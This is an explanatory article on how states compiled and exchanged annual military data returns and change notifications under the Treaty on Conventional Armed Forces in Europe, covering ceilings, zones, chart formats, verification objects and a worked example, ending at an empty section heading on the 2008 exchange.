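# Annual information exchange and change notifications under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

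## What the treaty limited and which states reported

Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty), the NATO countries and the countries of the former Soviet-led Warsaw Pact exchanged military inventories every year. Each December, every member gave the others an annual return, a set of charts listing the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each unit held and where it kept them. Between returns, a state sent a change notification when it reorganised its forces or when a unit's holdings in any one category changed by a tenth or more. At most, thirty states took part. Russia stopped reporting in 2007 and left the treaty in 2023, after which the NATO members suspended their participation.

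The annual returns supported the treaty's limits on weapons. The preamble gives the treaty's purpose as eliminating "the capability for launching surprise attack" and for starting a large offensive in Europe (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993). In the 1980s the Soviet Union had far more conventional weapons on the continent than anyone else, and the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (2023) describes equal ceilings for the two alliances as the way to remove that advantage. The negotiators limited weapons in the treaty and left troop numbers to a separate political agreement. They had reason to be cautious about troop numbers, since earlier talks on them had run from 1973 to 1989 without result. Lowenthal's *The CFE Treaty* (1992) lists the validity of the data exchanged in those talks among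 the points the two sides never agreed on.

### The ceilings

The treaty set the same ceilings for two groups of states parties, the sixteen NATO members of 1990 and the six Warsaw Pact members of that year (the eastern group). Each group was limited to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Equipment that counts against these ceilings is known as treaty-limited equipment.

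Article IV of the treaty limits each group of states to 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, which agrees with the preamble's total of 60,000 for both groups. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) mistakenly gives the figure as 36,000.

The treaty also barred any one country from holding more than about a third of all the equipment in the area. The table compares these limits with the holdings that the two groups declared for November 1990, as corrected in February 1991 and reproduced in *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991).

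| Category | Ceiling for each group | Most that one state could hold | NATO group declared | Eastern group declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 24,366 | 31,713 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 34,228 | 41,832 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 20,744 | 24,754 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,708 | 8,368 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,594 | 1,662 |

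The Soviet Union alone declared 20,725 tanks, more than the treaty allowed its entire group. The eastern group therefore had to make most of the cuts, including well over a third of its tanks. Neither group had to give up any attack helicopters.

Each group divided its ceiling among its members, and each state then notified all the others of its maximum levels, which became its national limits. A state could raise its maximum on 90 days' notice, but if the increase would push the group over a ceiling, another member had to give up the same amount. The NATO shares of 1990 added up to 19,142 tanks, against a group ceiling of 20,000, so an ally could in principle add up to 858 before anyone else had to cut. The eastern shares added up to exactly 20,000, so any increase by one member required an equal cut elsewhere in the group.

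The treaty also limited how many weapons could be in active units rather than in storage. Each group could have 20,000 tanks, with no more than 16,500 in active units. The other 3,500 had to be kept in designated permanent storage sites, which were depots with a continuous fence, at most three gates for equipment and no combat units inside. Apart from a small allowance for repairs, a state had to notify all the other members 42 days before removing tanks from storage, which made a surprise attack harder to prepare.

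### The area, its zones and stationed forces

All these numbers applied only inside the area of application, which was the members' land territory in Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, including islands, and covered more than six million square kilometres. The area excluded Soviet territory east of the Urals, North America and the south-eastern part of Turkey, so a tank moved to Siberia was no longer counted.

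A group that respected its overall ceiling could still have massed all its equipment on the border between the alliances. To prevent this, the negotiators drew zones inside the area and gave each its own limits for tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery, but not for aircraft or helicopters. The three inner zones are nested, so equipment in the central zone also counts in the two larger ones. A separate flank zone covers the northern and southern edges of the continent. The limits below are for each group's active units, with the countries and Soviet military districts as they stood in 1990.

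| Zone | NATO territory | Eastern territory | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands | Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland | 7,500 | 11,250 | 5,000 |
| Second (central zone plus) | Denmark, France, Italy, United Kingdom | Baltic, Byelorussian, Carpathian and Kiev districts | 10,300 | 19,260 | 9,100 |
| Third (second zone plus) | Portugal, Spain | Moscow and Volga-Ural districts | 11,800 | 21,400 | 11,000 |
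| Flank | Greece, Iceland, Norway, Turkey | Bulgaria, Romania; Leningrad, Odessa, North Caucasus and Transcaucasus districts | 4,700 | 5,900 | 6,000 |

The flank limits equal the limits for the whole area minus those for the third zone. For tanks, 16,500 minus 11,800 leaves 4,700. The flank limits later caused the most trouble. Russia objected that the treaty restricted where it could put its own tanks on its own soil, a restriction that only Ukraine shared among the other members. In 1996 the members shrank the part of Russia to which the original flank limits applied, without changing Russia's overall total.

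Equipment counted against the state that owned it, wherever in the area it stood. This rule mattered for stationed forces, which one member kept on another's territory. The United States and Canada had no territory in the area, so all the equipment they reported belonged to stationed forces, including 5,904 American and 77 Canadian tanks in the corrected figures for 1990. After German unification in October 1990, Soviet units in eastern Germany were on a NATO member's territory, but their tanks still counted as Soviet, under the eastern group's limit for the central zone. No state could station forces in another without that state's agreement.

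### From 22 signatories to 30 members

The Warsaw Pact dissolved within months of the treaty's signature, and the Soviet Union broke up soon after, before the treaty entered into force. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were the first to leave the Soviet Union. In October 1991 the treaty's members acknowledged that the three countries were no longer part of the area it covered, and the Soviet government committed itself to keep counting the equipment it still had there.

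When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, eight of its successors took over its obligations: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine. They divided the Soviet share of the weapons among themselves in an agreement at Tashkent on 15 May 1992, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* summarises, and signed the treaty at a conference in Oslo on 5 June. With eight states in place of one, the treaty had 29 members. After Czechoslovakia split, a conference on 5 February 1993 accepted the Czech Republic and Slovakia as its legal successors, which raised the membership to 30, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. The Netherlands keeps the treaty's official documents.

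The Oslo conference noted that the Warsaw Pact no longer existed but kept the two groups of states, now as lists of names, so the treaty continued to balance NATO against an alliance that had dissolved. By January 2007, 22 of the 30 treaty members belonged to NATO, including six from the eastern list.

### The dates

- **19 November 1990.** Twenty-two states sign the treaty in Paris.
- **17 July 1992.** The members, by now 29, begin to apply the whole treaty provisionally.
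- **9 November 1992.** The treaty formally enters into force.
- **November 1995.** The period for reductions ends and the ceilings take effect.
- **19 November 1999.** The members sign an adapted treaty, which never takes effect.

A protocol put the duty to exchange data into provisional effect on the day the treaty was signed, two years before the treaty as a whole became binding. The states had presented their first data books in Vienna the day before the signing.

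The treaty took effect provisionally in July 1992 but formally only in November, because ratification was slow. Every member had to ratify it before it could enter into force, and as the Helsinki summit of July 1992 approached, Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan were not going to do so in time. A history of the American inspection agency's work, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, credits the US negotiator Lynn Hansen with proposing that the states start applying the treaty anyway. The other states agreed, and *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992) made 17 July the date from which all the treaty's deadlines would run. The 40 months for reductions therefore ended in November 1995, rather than in March 1996 as they would have if counted from the formal entry into force.

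Russia, Ukraine and Belarus missed the deadline for disposing of some of their equipment. At their first review conference, in May 1996, the members announced that they had together disposed of more than 58,000 items, including some they had not been required to give up.

The adapted treaty of 1999 would have replaced the two groups with a ceiling for each country and another for its territory. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia completed ratification, while Ukraine ratified the treaty but never deposited its ratification documents. The NATO members refused to ratify until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, which it had promised to do when it signed. The returns therefore continued to follow the 1990 text, with its groups and zones.

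### The Joint Consultative Group

The treaty created a standing body in Vienna, the Joint Consultative Group, to handle disagreements, including those over reported figures. All thirty member states had a seat. The group met in regular session twice a year, and any member could call an extra session, which had to open within 15 days. Any member could put any question about the treaty on the agenda, from a suspected violation to an ambiguous definition. The proceedings were confidential unless the group decided otherwise.

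The Joint Consultative Group took decisions by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection from a member. A state under suspicion could therefore block a finding against itself, and as Lowenthal pointed out, the group had no powers of enforcement. It could, however, oblige a government to answer in front of all the others. The treaty classes changes to the layout of the annual return as minor technical matters, so the group could also agree on those without sending them back to thirty parliaments.

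### Why the ceilings needed declarations

Unlike missile silos, tanks can move to another town overnight, and in 1990 the two groups of states had more than 56,000 of them in the treaty area. Koulik and Kokoski wrote that keeping track of every item was impossible in practice, and Lowenthal thought that no arrangement could produce an exact count. Negotiators had considered stronger measures, such as permanent observers at factory gates. The United States wanted these observers at first, but its allies feared for their industrial secrets, and the idea went no further.

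That left satellites and other remote sensors. The treaty forbids members to interfere with one another's satellites or to hide equipment from them, but it allows ordinary cover during training, maintenance and operations, so a tank in a workshop could legally be out of sight. A photograph of equipment in the open shows how many items there are and usually their type, but not which state owns them. A T-72 tank in Poland in 1991 might have counted towards Poland's maximum of 1,730 tanks or the Soviet Union's maximum of 13,150.

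A photograph also cannot show whether a vehicle counted under the treaty. The treaty exempts equipment that is awaiting export, used only for research, or in transit through the area for no more than seven days. It exempts armoured personnel carriers held by internal security forces, but the same model counts in an army regiment. The MT-LB, a light Soviet armoured carrier, no longer counted once a workshop had removed the seats on the left-hand side and welded the ammunition racks to the side and floor at six points or more, so that it could not carry an infantry squad. These changes were not visible from above.

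Only the states themselves could supply figures for their holdings, and these were needed before reductions began. Each state had to destroy or convert at least the difference between its declared holdings and its maximum level. A state with a maximum of 1,000 tanks that owned 1,400 would have to dispose of 400 if it declared them all. If it declared only 1,250, it would have to dispose of 250 and could keep 150 undeclared tanks above its limit. The declared holdings also determined how many inspections a state had to accept.

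A government that means to cheat may also lie in its return. The drafters allowed for this in Article XIII, which makes each state responsible for its own information and provides that receiving a return does not mean accepting it. Intelligence services could compare the figures with their own estimates, but those estimates were not always accurate. Lowenthal recalled that the United States had apparently not known of the SS-23 missiles in East Germany, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia until the Warsaw Pact collapsed, and that access to East German military records had revealed further errors.

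The better safeguard was that each return had to assign a number to a particular regiment at particular coordinates, which made a false return easier to disprove from outside than a false national total. Suppose a satellite picture shows 60 tanks at a barracks. No rule forbids 60 tanks there, so the picture alone proves no violation. But if the owner's return lists 31, other members can ask about the remaining 29 or send inspectors to count the tanks.

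## Compiling the annual return

The officer who compiled a state's annual return worked from two parts of the treaty. The *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* sets out what a state must report, and the *Annex on the Format for the Exchange of Information* contains the blank charts and the rules for filling them in. The eight charts are numbered I to VI, with two versions each of Charts II and III. A state had to supply them in print, in English, French, German, Italian, Russian or Spanish. A cover page gave the name of the state, the language, the date of the exchange and the date for which the figures were valid. Each chart line had a number, so another government could ask about a particular entry without ambiguity.

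The officer compiling the return first had to decide which equipment to include and under which heading. This was easy for a tank regiment's equipment in barracks but harder for tanks in a depot, a border guards' garage or a factory yard.

### Equipment in service and in storage

Most of a return covered equipment in service with the armed forces. For each unit with treaty-limited equipment, the officer reported the unit's name, its peacetime location and its holdings in each of the five limited categories. The officer also had to report eight kinds of equipment that do not count against the ceilings:

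- look-alikes of armoured personnel carriers
- look-alikes of armoured infantry fighting vehicles
- armoured vehicles that carry and lay bridges
- combat support helicopters, which may have guns and unguided rockets but lack the guided weapons and aiming systems of an attack helicopter
- unarmed transport helicopters
- primary trainer aircraft
- combat-capable trainer aircraft that a state had converted into unarmed ones
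- the R and K versions of the Soviet Mi-24 helicopter, where the treaty exempted them

The return still had to include units that had only these eight kinds of equipment. Bridge-layers had a separate limit of 740 in active units for each group of states, so the officer had to show how many were in such units.

Some states also keep tanks outside the army and air force, for instance in marine units. The officer reported these with the same details, in a block at the end of Chart III. The treaty's first serious dispute was over whether the Soviet Union's naval infantry and coastal defence weapons counted against its limits.

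Weapons fell outside the tighter limits on active units only if they were in a designated permanent storage site. A tank in any other army depot counted as active, even if nobody had driven it for years. A tank that had left a designated site for repair still counted as stored, provided the state followed the treaty's rules on removals. The officer also listed the equipment at independent repair units, training establishments, military airfields and the sites where the state was destroying its surplus.

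### Equipment outside the armed forces

Section IV of the protocol also required a state to report tanks and aircraft that it owned but its armed forces did not use, if they were "of potential military significance". The detail required depended on who had them and why. The last column of the table follows from the counting rules in the treaty text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published.

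| Equipment | What the return gave | Did it count against the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and specialised attack helicopters of internal security forces | Each site, with numbers and types | Yes |
| Armoured infantry fighting vehicles of internal security forces | Each site, with numbers and types | Only those above 1,000 |
| Armoured personnel carriers, heavy armament combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters of internal security forces | Totals for each administrative region | No |
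| Decommissioned equipment awaiting disposal | Each site, with numbers and types | No |
| Tanks and armoured combat vehicles already counted as reduced and awaiting conversion to civilian use | Each site, with numbers and types | No |
| Equipment awaiting export or under refurbishment for export | Location of the larger sites, and overall numbers | No |
| Equipment used only for research and development | National total in each category | No |

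The detail required for internal security forces closely matched the treaty's limits. A border guard's tank counted the same as an army tank, so other states needed to know where it was. Up to 1,000 fighting vehicles were exempt, of which no more than 600 could be in the flank zone, and checking either number required a list of sites. Armoured personnel carriers in these forces were exempt regardless of number, so a regional total was enough.

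Decommissioned equipment was exempt, but the officer still had to list every site that held it. The treaty limited each state to eight such sites and to 250 decommissioned items or one per cent of its declared holdings, whichever was greater. Without the cap on quantity, a government could have withdrawn a few thousand tanks from service on paper and kept them in working order.

The rules for export equipment were looser. The officer had to give an identifiable location only for sites that normally held more than 15 tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces combined, more than five combat aircraft or more than ten attack helicopters. Equipment at smaller sites still went into the overall numbers, but a state could have kept 15 tanks at each of ten yards without giving the location of any of them.

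Two rules made exemptions a poor way to hide tanks. Exemptions applied only to equipment that a state handled in line with its normal practices. If a state reported an unusually high number of exempt items in more than two successive annual returns, any member could ask it in the Joint Consultative Group to explain why. A state also had to keep export equipment away from declared sites, except for up to ten sites it had named in the previous year's return, where the equipment had to be easy to tell apart from the army's own.

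The officer left three kinds of equipment out of the return altogether: equipment still being manufactured, pieces in historical collections, and equipment crossing the area within seven days on its way elsewhere. A new tank therefore did not appear in any chart until it was finished.

### Look-alikes

Armies build many vehicles on the chassis of a troop carrier, including command posts, radio vehicles and carriers for anti-tank missiles. The treaty classes such a vehicle as a look-alike if it resembles an armoured personnel carrier or infantry fighting vehicle from the outside, has no gun of 20 millimetres or more, and has an interior that cannot hold a combat infantry squad. The treaty's lists of types include the tracked YPR-765 among the armoured personnel carriers, among the infantry fighting vehicles when it has a 25-millimetre gun, and among the look-alikes in its command-post and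 missile versions.

Look-alikes did not count against any ceiling, but other states could not have checked the remaining figures without them. If a regiment has 40 armoured personnel carriers and 12 command vehicles on the same chassis, an observer counts 52 vehicles. If the return lists only the 40, other states have reason to suspect 12 undeclared carriers. If it also lists the 12 look-alikes, the count matches, and other states need only check that those 12 cannot carry a squad. Regular reporting also made reclassification visible. If a return listed 100 fewer carriers and 100 more look-alikes than the previous one, other governments could ask whether the seats had really been removed.

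The officer did not report armoured ambulances. The treaty counts them neither as armoured combat vehicles nor as look-alikes, because the Geneva Convention of 1949 gives ambulances a special status. A visitor to the regiment might therefore see a few more vehicles than the return listed.

### Charts I to IV

**Chart I** shows the command structure and contains no weapons. The officer made one list for the land forces and another for the air and air defence forces, each starting at the highest level of command. For a corps, for example, the officer listed the independent regiments and battalions, depots and training establishments, then each division with its regiments, before going on to the next corps. The lists went down to the brigade or regiment and, in the air force, to the wing or air regiment. Battalions were listed only if they were independent, meaning that they reported directly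 to a command above brigade level. Each line gave the unit's name and type and the two commands immediately above it.

Each line also had a record number unique to that unit, which the officer used in all the other charts and in every later return. Armies often rename and move their units, and a foreign analyst could use the number to establish that this year's "4th Tank Brigade" in one town was last year's "12th Guards Regiment" in another.

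Armies use different names for the same level of command, so the treaty adds "or equivalent" to nearly every level it names. The officer compiling the return therefore had some discretion, and other states could query the result. In 1991 Soviet representatives repeatedly asked why Britain listed certain "regiments" as battalions. Britain replied that these units were the size of battalions and were called regiments for historical reasons.

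Chart II gives a state's overall holdings. Chart IIA covers tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery, by type and by zone, with a separate column for the number in designated permanent storage sites. It splits armoured combat vehicles into personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament vehicles, because the treaty has additional limits on the last two. Chart IIB covers combat aircraft and attack helicopters, which are not broken down by zone. Because the inner zones are nested, a tank in Poland appeared in the figures for the whole area and for the third, second and central zones, so adding up the figures would have counted it four times.

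Chart III is the core of the return because it links weapons to units and places. Chart IIIA covers the land forces and Chart IIIB the air and air defence forces. Each line gives the unit's record number, name, location and holdings, as well as the host country if the unit is stationed abroad. Chart IIIB has an extra column for any tanks, artillery or armoured vehicles that belong to the air force.

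The location consisted of a place name and coordinates accurate to the nearest 10 seconds of arc. Ten seconds of latitude is about 310 metres, so rounding could shift the reported position by at most about 155 metres north or south, and less east or west. That was accurate enough to find the right barracks in a satellite picture.

For an army or corps, the officer gave only a total for each category of weapon, such as 310 tanks, but from the division downwards gave numbers by type, such as 248 T-72s and 62 T-55s. Listing types made the figures more useful to other states, because a modern tank and one from the 1950s counted the same against a ceiling but differed greatly in battle. It also made the return easier to check, because a picture of T-80s at a regiment that had reported only T-55s would contradict the return even if the total was right.

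Both versions of Chart III have a column headed "NOT USED". The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on the Format*, a US government commentary, explains that the column was a placeholder for each unit's number of troops, which the treaty did not limit.

Chart IV listed the equipment outside the armed forces. For each entry, the officer had to cite the clause of Section IV that covered it, so other states could see which exemption, if any, the state was relying on. For example, if an entry listed 30 tanks, all 30 counted under the clause for internal security forces, but none counted under the clause for decommissioned equipment.

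### Objects of verification

Chart V rearranges the same information for inspectors, by place, and its basic unit is the object of verification. Each object was one item that an inspection team could ask to inspect, and the number of inspections that a state had to accept was a percentage of its objects. The *Protocol on Inspection* defines them. Leaving aside wording that only lawyers need, the following are objects of verification:

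- a brigade, regiment, air wing, air regiment, independent battalion or independent squadron that holds treaty-limited equipment
- a battalion or squadron that belongs to one of these larger units but has a separate location, if it holds treaty-limited equipment there
- a designated permanent storage site, another military depot that does not belong to a unit, an independent repair unit, a training establishment or a military airfield, if treaty-limited equipment is permanently or routinely present
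- a site where a state destroys or converts its surplus equipment
- a division or other high-level formation that has no brigade or regiment under it, if companies or other units smaller than a battalion hold treaty-limited equipment and answer directly to it

An airfield qualified as an object only if at least six combat aircraft or combat helicopters regularly flew from it. A training establishment qualified only if the unit there used at least 30 items of treaty-limited equipment, or more than 12 in any one category. Neither counted separately if the site already contained another object, since that would have counted the site twice.

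The rule on divisions is the least obvious, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, another US government commentary, gives examples. If a division consists of one independent battalion and several independent companies, all with treaty-limited equipment, both the division and the battalion are objects, because the companies would otherwise belong to no object. If the division has a regiment as well as the companies, only the regiment is an object. Inspectors could still see the companies' equipment if it shared a declared site with the regiment.

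Some armed units were not objects of verification, including internal security forces and units that had only look-alikes. According to the American commentary, marine units were also outside the definition, even though their tanks counted against the limits. Inspectors could look for these tanks only through a challenge inspection, which a state had the right to refuse.

#### The 15-kilometre rule

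A battalion in the same barracks as its brigade was part of the brigade's object, while one with its own barracks elsewhere was a separate object. Battalions were commonly only a few kilometres from their brigade, however, and under the protocol they may count as not separately located if they are no more than 15 kilometres from their headquarters or from one another.

The American commentary reads the word "may" in the rule as leaving the choice to the state that owns the battalion. A state with a battalion 12 kilometres from its brigade could report one object or two, and reporting one reduced the number of inspections it had to accept by a fraction. The reference to battalions near "each other" seems to extend the rule further. On a literal reading, a battalion 22 kilometres from headquarters could count as part of its brigade if it was ten kilometres from another of the brigade's battalions.

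The number of objects depended on how many weapons an army had and on how it organised and housed them. An army with large regiments in a few big garrisons had fewer objects than one that spread the same equipment among many small ones. Koulik and Kokoski reproduce the numbers that states declared in February 1991. The Soviet Union had 910 objects, Germany 470, Luxembourg two and Iceland none. NATO's members together had 1,899 and the eastern group 1,507, although the eastern group had declared some 7,000 more tanks.

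### Charts V and VI

**Chart V** lists declared sites in alphabetical order. A declared site is a facility or precisely defined area that contains at least one object of verification. It includes everything within its outer boundary, plus associated firing ranges, training areas, workshops, stores, helicopter airfields and railway loading points where the reported kinds of equipment are permanently or routinely present. Each site had its own permanent record number, separate from those of the units there.

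For each site the officer gave the coordinates, the objects located there and the equipment of each object. The objects were numbered consecutively through the whole chart, so the last number equalled the state's total. If the last object in the Soviet chart was number 910, every other government knew to base its calculation of inspections on 910.

Some equipment at a site did not belong to the objects there. If ten tanks from one brigade were at another brigade's training ground, the officer entered them at the training ground with the name and record number of their owner. The officer labelled equipment outside the armed forces "security", "decommissioned", "export", "reduced" or "research". These labels filled some of the gaps in Chart IV, which gave only national totals for research equipment. Chart V had to show the number of research items at each declared site that held any.

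**Chart VI** listed the points of entry, where inspection teams entered and left the country. It gave each one's number, name and coordinates, and whether teams could come by air, sea or land. Chart V gave the relevant point of entry for every declared site, so a team visiting a particular regiment knew in advance where to arrive.

One requirement of the protocol, in Section VI, had no chart. For three years after withdrawing all the reportable equipment from a declared site, a state had to give the site's location if its armed forces were still using it. Otherwise an empty tank barracks would have dropped out of the return, even though it could easily be filled again.

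### An example: one brigade in three charts

A hypothetical small state has one division, the 2nd, with two tank brigades. The 4th Tank Brigade has two tank battalions at its headquarters in Arnfeld, each with 31 T-72 tanks. Its artillery battalion, with 18 2S1 self-propelled howitzers, is at Brenk, 22 kilometres to the north. The 5th Tank Brigade has a single site, at Corvin, with 31 T-72s and 18 howitzers. The state also keeps 40 T-55s in a designated permanent storage site at Dolna, and its border guards have another six T-55s at their own post.

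In Chart I, the 4th Tank Brigade takes up one line:

| Line | Record number | Unit | Next higher command | Command above that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0110 | 2nd Division | 1st Corps | Army Command |
| 3 | 0111 | 4th Tank Brigade | 2nd Division | 1st Corps |
| 4 | 0113 | 5th Tank Brigade | 2nd Division | 1st Corps |

Neither the tank battalions nor the artillery battalion appear, because they belong to the brigade and Chart I has no lines below that level except for independent battalions. Record number 0112 is also absent. It belongs to the artillery battalion, which has its first entry in Chart III:

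| Line | Record number | Unit or site | Location | Battle tanks | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0110 | 2nd Division | Corvin, 50°05′30″N 20°40′10″E | 93 T-72 | 36 2S1 |
| 3 | 0111 | 4th Tank Brigade | Arnfeld, 50°10′20″N 20°15′00″E | 62 T-72 | 0 |
| 4 | 0112 | Artillery Battalion, 4th Tank Brigade | Brenk, 50°22′10″N 20°15′00″E | 0 | 18 2S1 |
| 5 | 0113 | 5th Tank Brigade | Corvin, 50°05′30″N 20°40′10″E | 31 T-72 | 18 2S1 |
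| 6 | 0120 | Dolna DPSS | Dolna, 50°01′40″N 20°05′20″E | 40 T-55 | 0 |

The annex prescribes the label DPSS for a designated permanent storage site. The division's line is the sum of the three lines below it, with 93 tanks (62 + 31) and 36 howitzers (18 + 18). The annex does not specify whether a brigade's line should include a battalion that is listed separately. The example leaves the guns at Brenk out of the brigade's line so that adding up the units does not count them twice.

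Chart V lists the same equipment by site:

| Line | Site number | Declared site | Point of entry | Object of verification | Battle tanks | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S01 | Arnfeld | 1 | No. 1: 4th Tank Brigade (0111) | 62 | 0 |
| 2 | S02 | Brenk | 1 | No. 2: Artillery Battalion (0112) | 0 | 18 |
| 3 | S03 | Corvin | 1 | No. 3: 5th Tank Brigade (0113) | 31 | 18 |
| 4 | S04 | Dolna | 1 | No. 4: Dolna DPSS (0120) | 40 | 0 |

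The 4th Tank Brigade counts as two objects of verification. The first is the brigade itself, because it is a brigade with treaty-limited equipment. The second is its artillery battalion, which holds treaty-limited equipment and is more than 15 kilometres from both the headquarters and the brigade's other battalions. The two tank battalions share the headquarters site and do not count separately.

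If the guns were 12 kilometres from Arnfeld, the state could treat the artillery battalion as part of the brigade. Chart III would then have no separate line for the battalion, the brigade's line would list 62 tanks and 18 howitzers, and Chart V would have three objects in all. The return would be less precise about location, because it would place the howitzers at Arnfeld when they were 12 kilometres away, and a satellite picture showing no guns at Arnfeld would not be evidence that the return was wrong. The state could also continue to report two objects, which would make its return more precise.

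### Making the totals agree

The same tank appeared in several charts, so the officer could check the return by arithmetic before sending it, and every other government could repeat the check on receiving it. For the invented state, the figures fit together like this:

| Source of the figure | Battle tanks | Artillery |
|---|---|---|
| Chart III: brigades, artillery battalion and Dolna | 133 | 36 |
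| Chart IV: border guards | 6 | 0 |
| Chart IIA: overall holdings | 139 | 36 |
| Chart IIA: of which in designated permanent storage | 40 | 0 |
| Chart V: all objects of verification | 133 | 36 |

Chart III lists 62, 31 and 40 tanks, a total of 133. This total excludes the division's 93 tanks because they are already counted under the brigades. Chart V must also total 133. Chart IIA totals 139 because it includes the border guards' six tanks, which count against the state's limit but are not in service with its armed forces and do not belong to any object. The totals by type must match as well. Chart IIA should list 93 T-72s and 46 T-55s. Forty of the T-55s are in storage, which leaves 99 tanks under the limit on active units.

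However, the reader of a return could not simply add Charts III and IV. If the state also had ten decommissioned tanks, they would appear in Chart IV but leave the figure in Chart IIA at 139. The reader needed the cited clauses to know which lines of Chart IV to add. A state with marines would have had another difference to allow for, because the marines' tanks belonged in Chart III but had no object in Chart V.

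Arithmetic of this kind could catch careless mistakes but not consistent omissions. If the 4th Tank Brigade handed over two tanks for scrap and the officer changed 62 to 60 in Chart III but forgot Chart V, the charts would differ by two, and the record number 0111 would identify the unit. If the officer left the 5th Tank Brigade out of every chart, the totals would still agree, at 102 in Charts III and V and 108 in Chart IIA. Other states could discover the missing 31 tanks only from evidence outside the return, such as photographs of Corvin.

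## Handing over the returns each December

The annual return was due in Vienna by 15 December, with figures valid on the following 1 January. Section VII of the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* set this deadline and also required three one-time returns. The dates below are calculated from 17 July 1992, when the members began to apply the treaty provisionally.

| Occasion | Return due | Figures valid as of |
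|---|---|---|
| Signature | 19 November 1990, with corrections by 17 February 1991 (90 days) | 19 November 1990 |
| Entry into force | 16 August 1992 (30 days) | 17 July 1992 |
| Every year from 1992 | 15 December | 1 January of the next year |
| End of the 40 months for reductions | November 1995, with no exact deadline | The day the period ended |

The yearly cycle began only once the treaty was in force, so no return was due in December 1991. The treaty required no full set of figures for almost 21 months after the first, while the Soviet Union broke up. The protocol also cancelled the first December return if the treaty entered into force within 60 days of it. The treaty formally entered into force on 9 November 1992, 36 days before 15 December, so a return was due that December only because the members counted from July.

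Under the 1996 agreement that shrank the flank zone, Russia had to repeat the annual data for the original flank area every six months, and for Kushchevskaya, a locality in the Krasnodar region, every three months.

### Reporting in December for January

A return handed over on 15 December described forces as they would stand on 1 January, so the officer compiling it had to account for planned changes. Suppose the invented state's 4th Tank Brigade has 62 tanks in mid-December and is due to transfer ten of them on 20 December to the 5th, which has 31. The return should list 52 tanks for the 4th and 41 for the 5th. Inspectors who visited the 4th on 18 December would still correctly count 62, because the new return would not yet be valid. If a shortage of railway wagons delayed the transfer until 5 January, the return would be wrong on its first day although the officer had reported honestly,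 and the state would need to correct it.

In exchange for this risk, every government had the figures on the day they took effect. The common date also made the returns easier to add up. If one member sold a tank to another in late December, it belonged only in the buyer's return. If each state had chosen its own date, the tank might have appeared in both returns or in neither.

The return gave a unit's peacetime location, but some of its tanks might have been in another country on 1 January. The adapted treaty of 1999, available from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), would have required a second notice by 21 January. In it, each state would have reported any tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery that were outside their listed peacetime country on 1 January, and where they were.

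### What came with the charts

States also handed over two yearly summaries of movements. One gave the numbers and types of treaty-limited equipment that had entered or left service with the armed forces in the previous 12 months. The other covered equipment in service that had entered the area of application, or had left it and stayed out, and gave the last reported location of anything that had left. This second summary did not include equipment that left and returned within seven days.

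These summaries allowed other governments to check each return against the previous one. A state might report 133 tanks, then over the next year take 20 new tanks into service, retire 15 and move ten out of the area. Its next return should list 128. If it listed 140, either the return or one of the summaries would be wrong, and other members could ask which.

At their first review conference, in May 1996, the members agreed to add practical items. The *Final Document of the First Conference* (1996) specifies an updated list of inspectors and transport crews, standing clearance numbers for aircraft, and the coming year's public holidays. Each state was also to notify the others of its passive quota, the number of inspections it had to accept. They could already calculate this from the number of objects of verification in Chart V, but stating it exposed any disagreement about the arithmetic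 before inspections began.

### From printed books to data files

Each member had to give its return to every other member, so a complete exchange among thirty members consisted of 870 sets of charts. Anyone who wanted to compare two years' entries for every regiment in a large army had to read them off the page or type them into a computer.

*Notification Requirements*, a set of US government answers to questions from the Senate in 1991, mentions work in the Joint Consultative Group on programs for an automated exchange. At the 1996 review conference, the members undertook to "endeavour" to supply the data on diskette in an agreed format as well as on paper. The written version remained the official one. The adapted treaty would have made the diskette compulsory, but it also kept paper as the official version.

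In later years, states could use shared software to produce the charts. The OSCE's *Conflict Prevention Centre's Support for the Annual Exchange of Military Information* (2019) describes an application called Automated Data Systems, which generated returns under the CFE Treaty and three other arrangements. One of these was the Vienna Document, a politically binding agreement among OSCE states with its own, less detailed annual exchange. The program turned a state's entries into data files with an agreed structure, a PDF or a printout. The OSCE wanted it to keep working as a stand-alone program in case security rules restricted where governments could install it.

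States later stopped using paper as the standard form for the Vienna Document exchange. Under the OSCE's *Electronic Annual Exchange of Military Information* (2022), they send a PDF and data files over the organisation's communications network, with a scanned letter certifying the information as authentic. Paper copies are available on request. The decision also applied to a separate exchange on worldwide holdings, but it did not change the CFE Treaty's rules.

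### The exchange of December 2008

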